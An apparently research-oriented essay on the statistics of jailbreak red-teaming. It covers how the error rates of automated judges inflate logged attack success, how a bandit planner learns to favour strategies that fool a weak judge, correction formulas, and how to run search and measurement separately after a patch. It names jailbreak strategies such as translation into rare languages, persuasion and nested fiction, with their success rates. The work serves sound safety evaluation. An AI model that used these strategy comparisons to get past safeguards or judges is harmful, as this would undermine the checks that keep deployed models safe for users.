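
If a judge detects a share $s$ of real jailbreaks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failed attempts (its false-positive rate), then a true success rate of $\theta$ gives

$$\text{logged rate}=s\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

If a judge has 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate, a true success rate of 40 percent produces a logged rate of 39 percent, and about 8 percent of the logged successes are false. If a patch cuts the true rate to 2 percent, the logged rate falls to 6.7 percent, and about 73 percent of the logged successes are false. The logged rate therefore falls less than sixfold, even though the patch made jailbreaks 20 times rarer.

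Published judges are about this accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled responses. The table shows the share of logged successes that would be false, calculated from the judges' scores on one dataset, JailMeter-Eva.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False successes at a true rate of 40% | False successes at a true rate of 2% |
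|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92% | 4% | 6% | 68% |
| StrongREJECT | 89% | 6% | 9% | 76% |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 12% | 19% | 88% |

JADES breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JailbreakBench asks a language model for a single verdict. Its accuracy was 85.5 percent, but only 22 percent of the responses in this dataset were jailbreaks, so a judge that never reported a jailbreak would have been right 78 percent of the time.

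A judge's accuracy in one study doesn't reliably carry over to another. *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced this dataset, reports that StrongREJECT detected only 25.7 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 89 percent in Mu's test. One likely reason is that the two studies ran StrongREJECT's instructions on different language models. In an older comparison, in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a keyword judge wrongly flagged 23 percent of harmless responses, and a small trained classifier missed 74 percent of jailbreaks.

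### A planner can learn to fool its judge

A planner that learns from a weak judge will favour whichever strategy produces the most false successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translation into less common languages succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when judged by keyword matching, which some of Red-Bandit's results rely on, but 2.7 percent of the time when judged by a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers checked 50 of the responses and found that 31 were only the request translated back into English.

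A planner would settle on translation with the keyword judge but choose persuasion with the stricter one, which scored persuasion as successful 52.7 percent of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the same language model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the results. A planner can also abandon a strategy that works because of its judge. For an attack based on nested fictional scenarios, a trained classifier found no successes, while the stricter judge counted 56 in 150.

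Using a second automated judge to confirm the successes may not help much. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled more than 6,000 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced selection of these, four other judges did little better than chance, and sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer. These were unusually hard cases, but a planner's log of successes also consists of responses that a judge has flagged as harmful.

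If the red team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the overall rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-f}{s-f},$$

where $\hat p$ is the logged rate. In the example, $(0.067-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)$ gives 2 percent again. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates themselves. At low success rates, this uncertainty is large. If people have labelled 100 failed attempts to measure the false-positive rate, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 percent it is meant to measure.

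After a patch, it is usually easier for people to read every logged success. In 1,000 attempts, the example judge would log about 67 successes, of which about 18 would be real, and it would miss about two other real ones.

### When can two success rates be compared?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same quantity.

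Many published comparisons fail the first condition. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a new attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests and an older one on 31 percent, but the new attack had 392 tries per request and the older one had only one. When they sent Llama 2 each plain harmful request 50 times, without a jailbreak, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many tries each one got and how it searched.

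The second condition can fail even when the judge is equally accurate on both versions. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. The judge scores one at 46 percent and the other at 60 because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for different models. A patch that changes how a model refuses could easily change the judge's error rates, so a red team should measure them again after each patch.

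It also matters whether the requests are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set and found that answering them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

### Separating search from measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that proves a weakness exists from red-teaming that measures how common successful attacks are. A bandit planner suits the first task, so a red team can let it search freely and then measure success rates in a separate set of attempts.

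| | Search | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of strategy | The planner decides | A fixed schedule, the same for both versions |
| Requests | Any | A fixed set that the search did not use |
| Tries per request | Flexible | The same for both versions |
| Judge | A fast automated judge | People, or a different judge that people have checked on both versions |
| Result | A list of confirmed jailbreaks | A success rate and interval for each strategy |

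Before a jailbreak goes on the list, the red team should run it several more times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that both the target and the judge behave partly at random, so a single success may be luck. It proposes counting a prompt only if it passes all of a set number of tests. That is too strict for a search, because a real jailbreak that works half the time would pass three tests in a row only one time in eight. The red team would do better to record how often each jailbreak works and keep any with at least one success that a person has confirmed.

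The measurement should include the old attacks, to check whether the patch blocks them, and the best attacks from a new search on the patched version. Testing only the old attacks may make the patch look better than it is, as it would have for the retraining of Gemini that Shi and colleagues tested. The patched and unpatched versions should get the same search budget.

With 100 measured attempts per strategy on each version, a red team could barely detect a fall in success rate from 20 to 10 percent. For seven strategies, that takes 700 attempts per version, although the results for one version can serve as the baseline for the next. A team with only 400 attempts between patches can't measure all seven this way. It could use 100 attempts to measure the attack the patch was meant to stop and 100 for its strongest other attack, leaving 200 for the planner's search.
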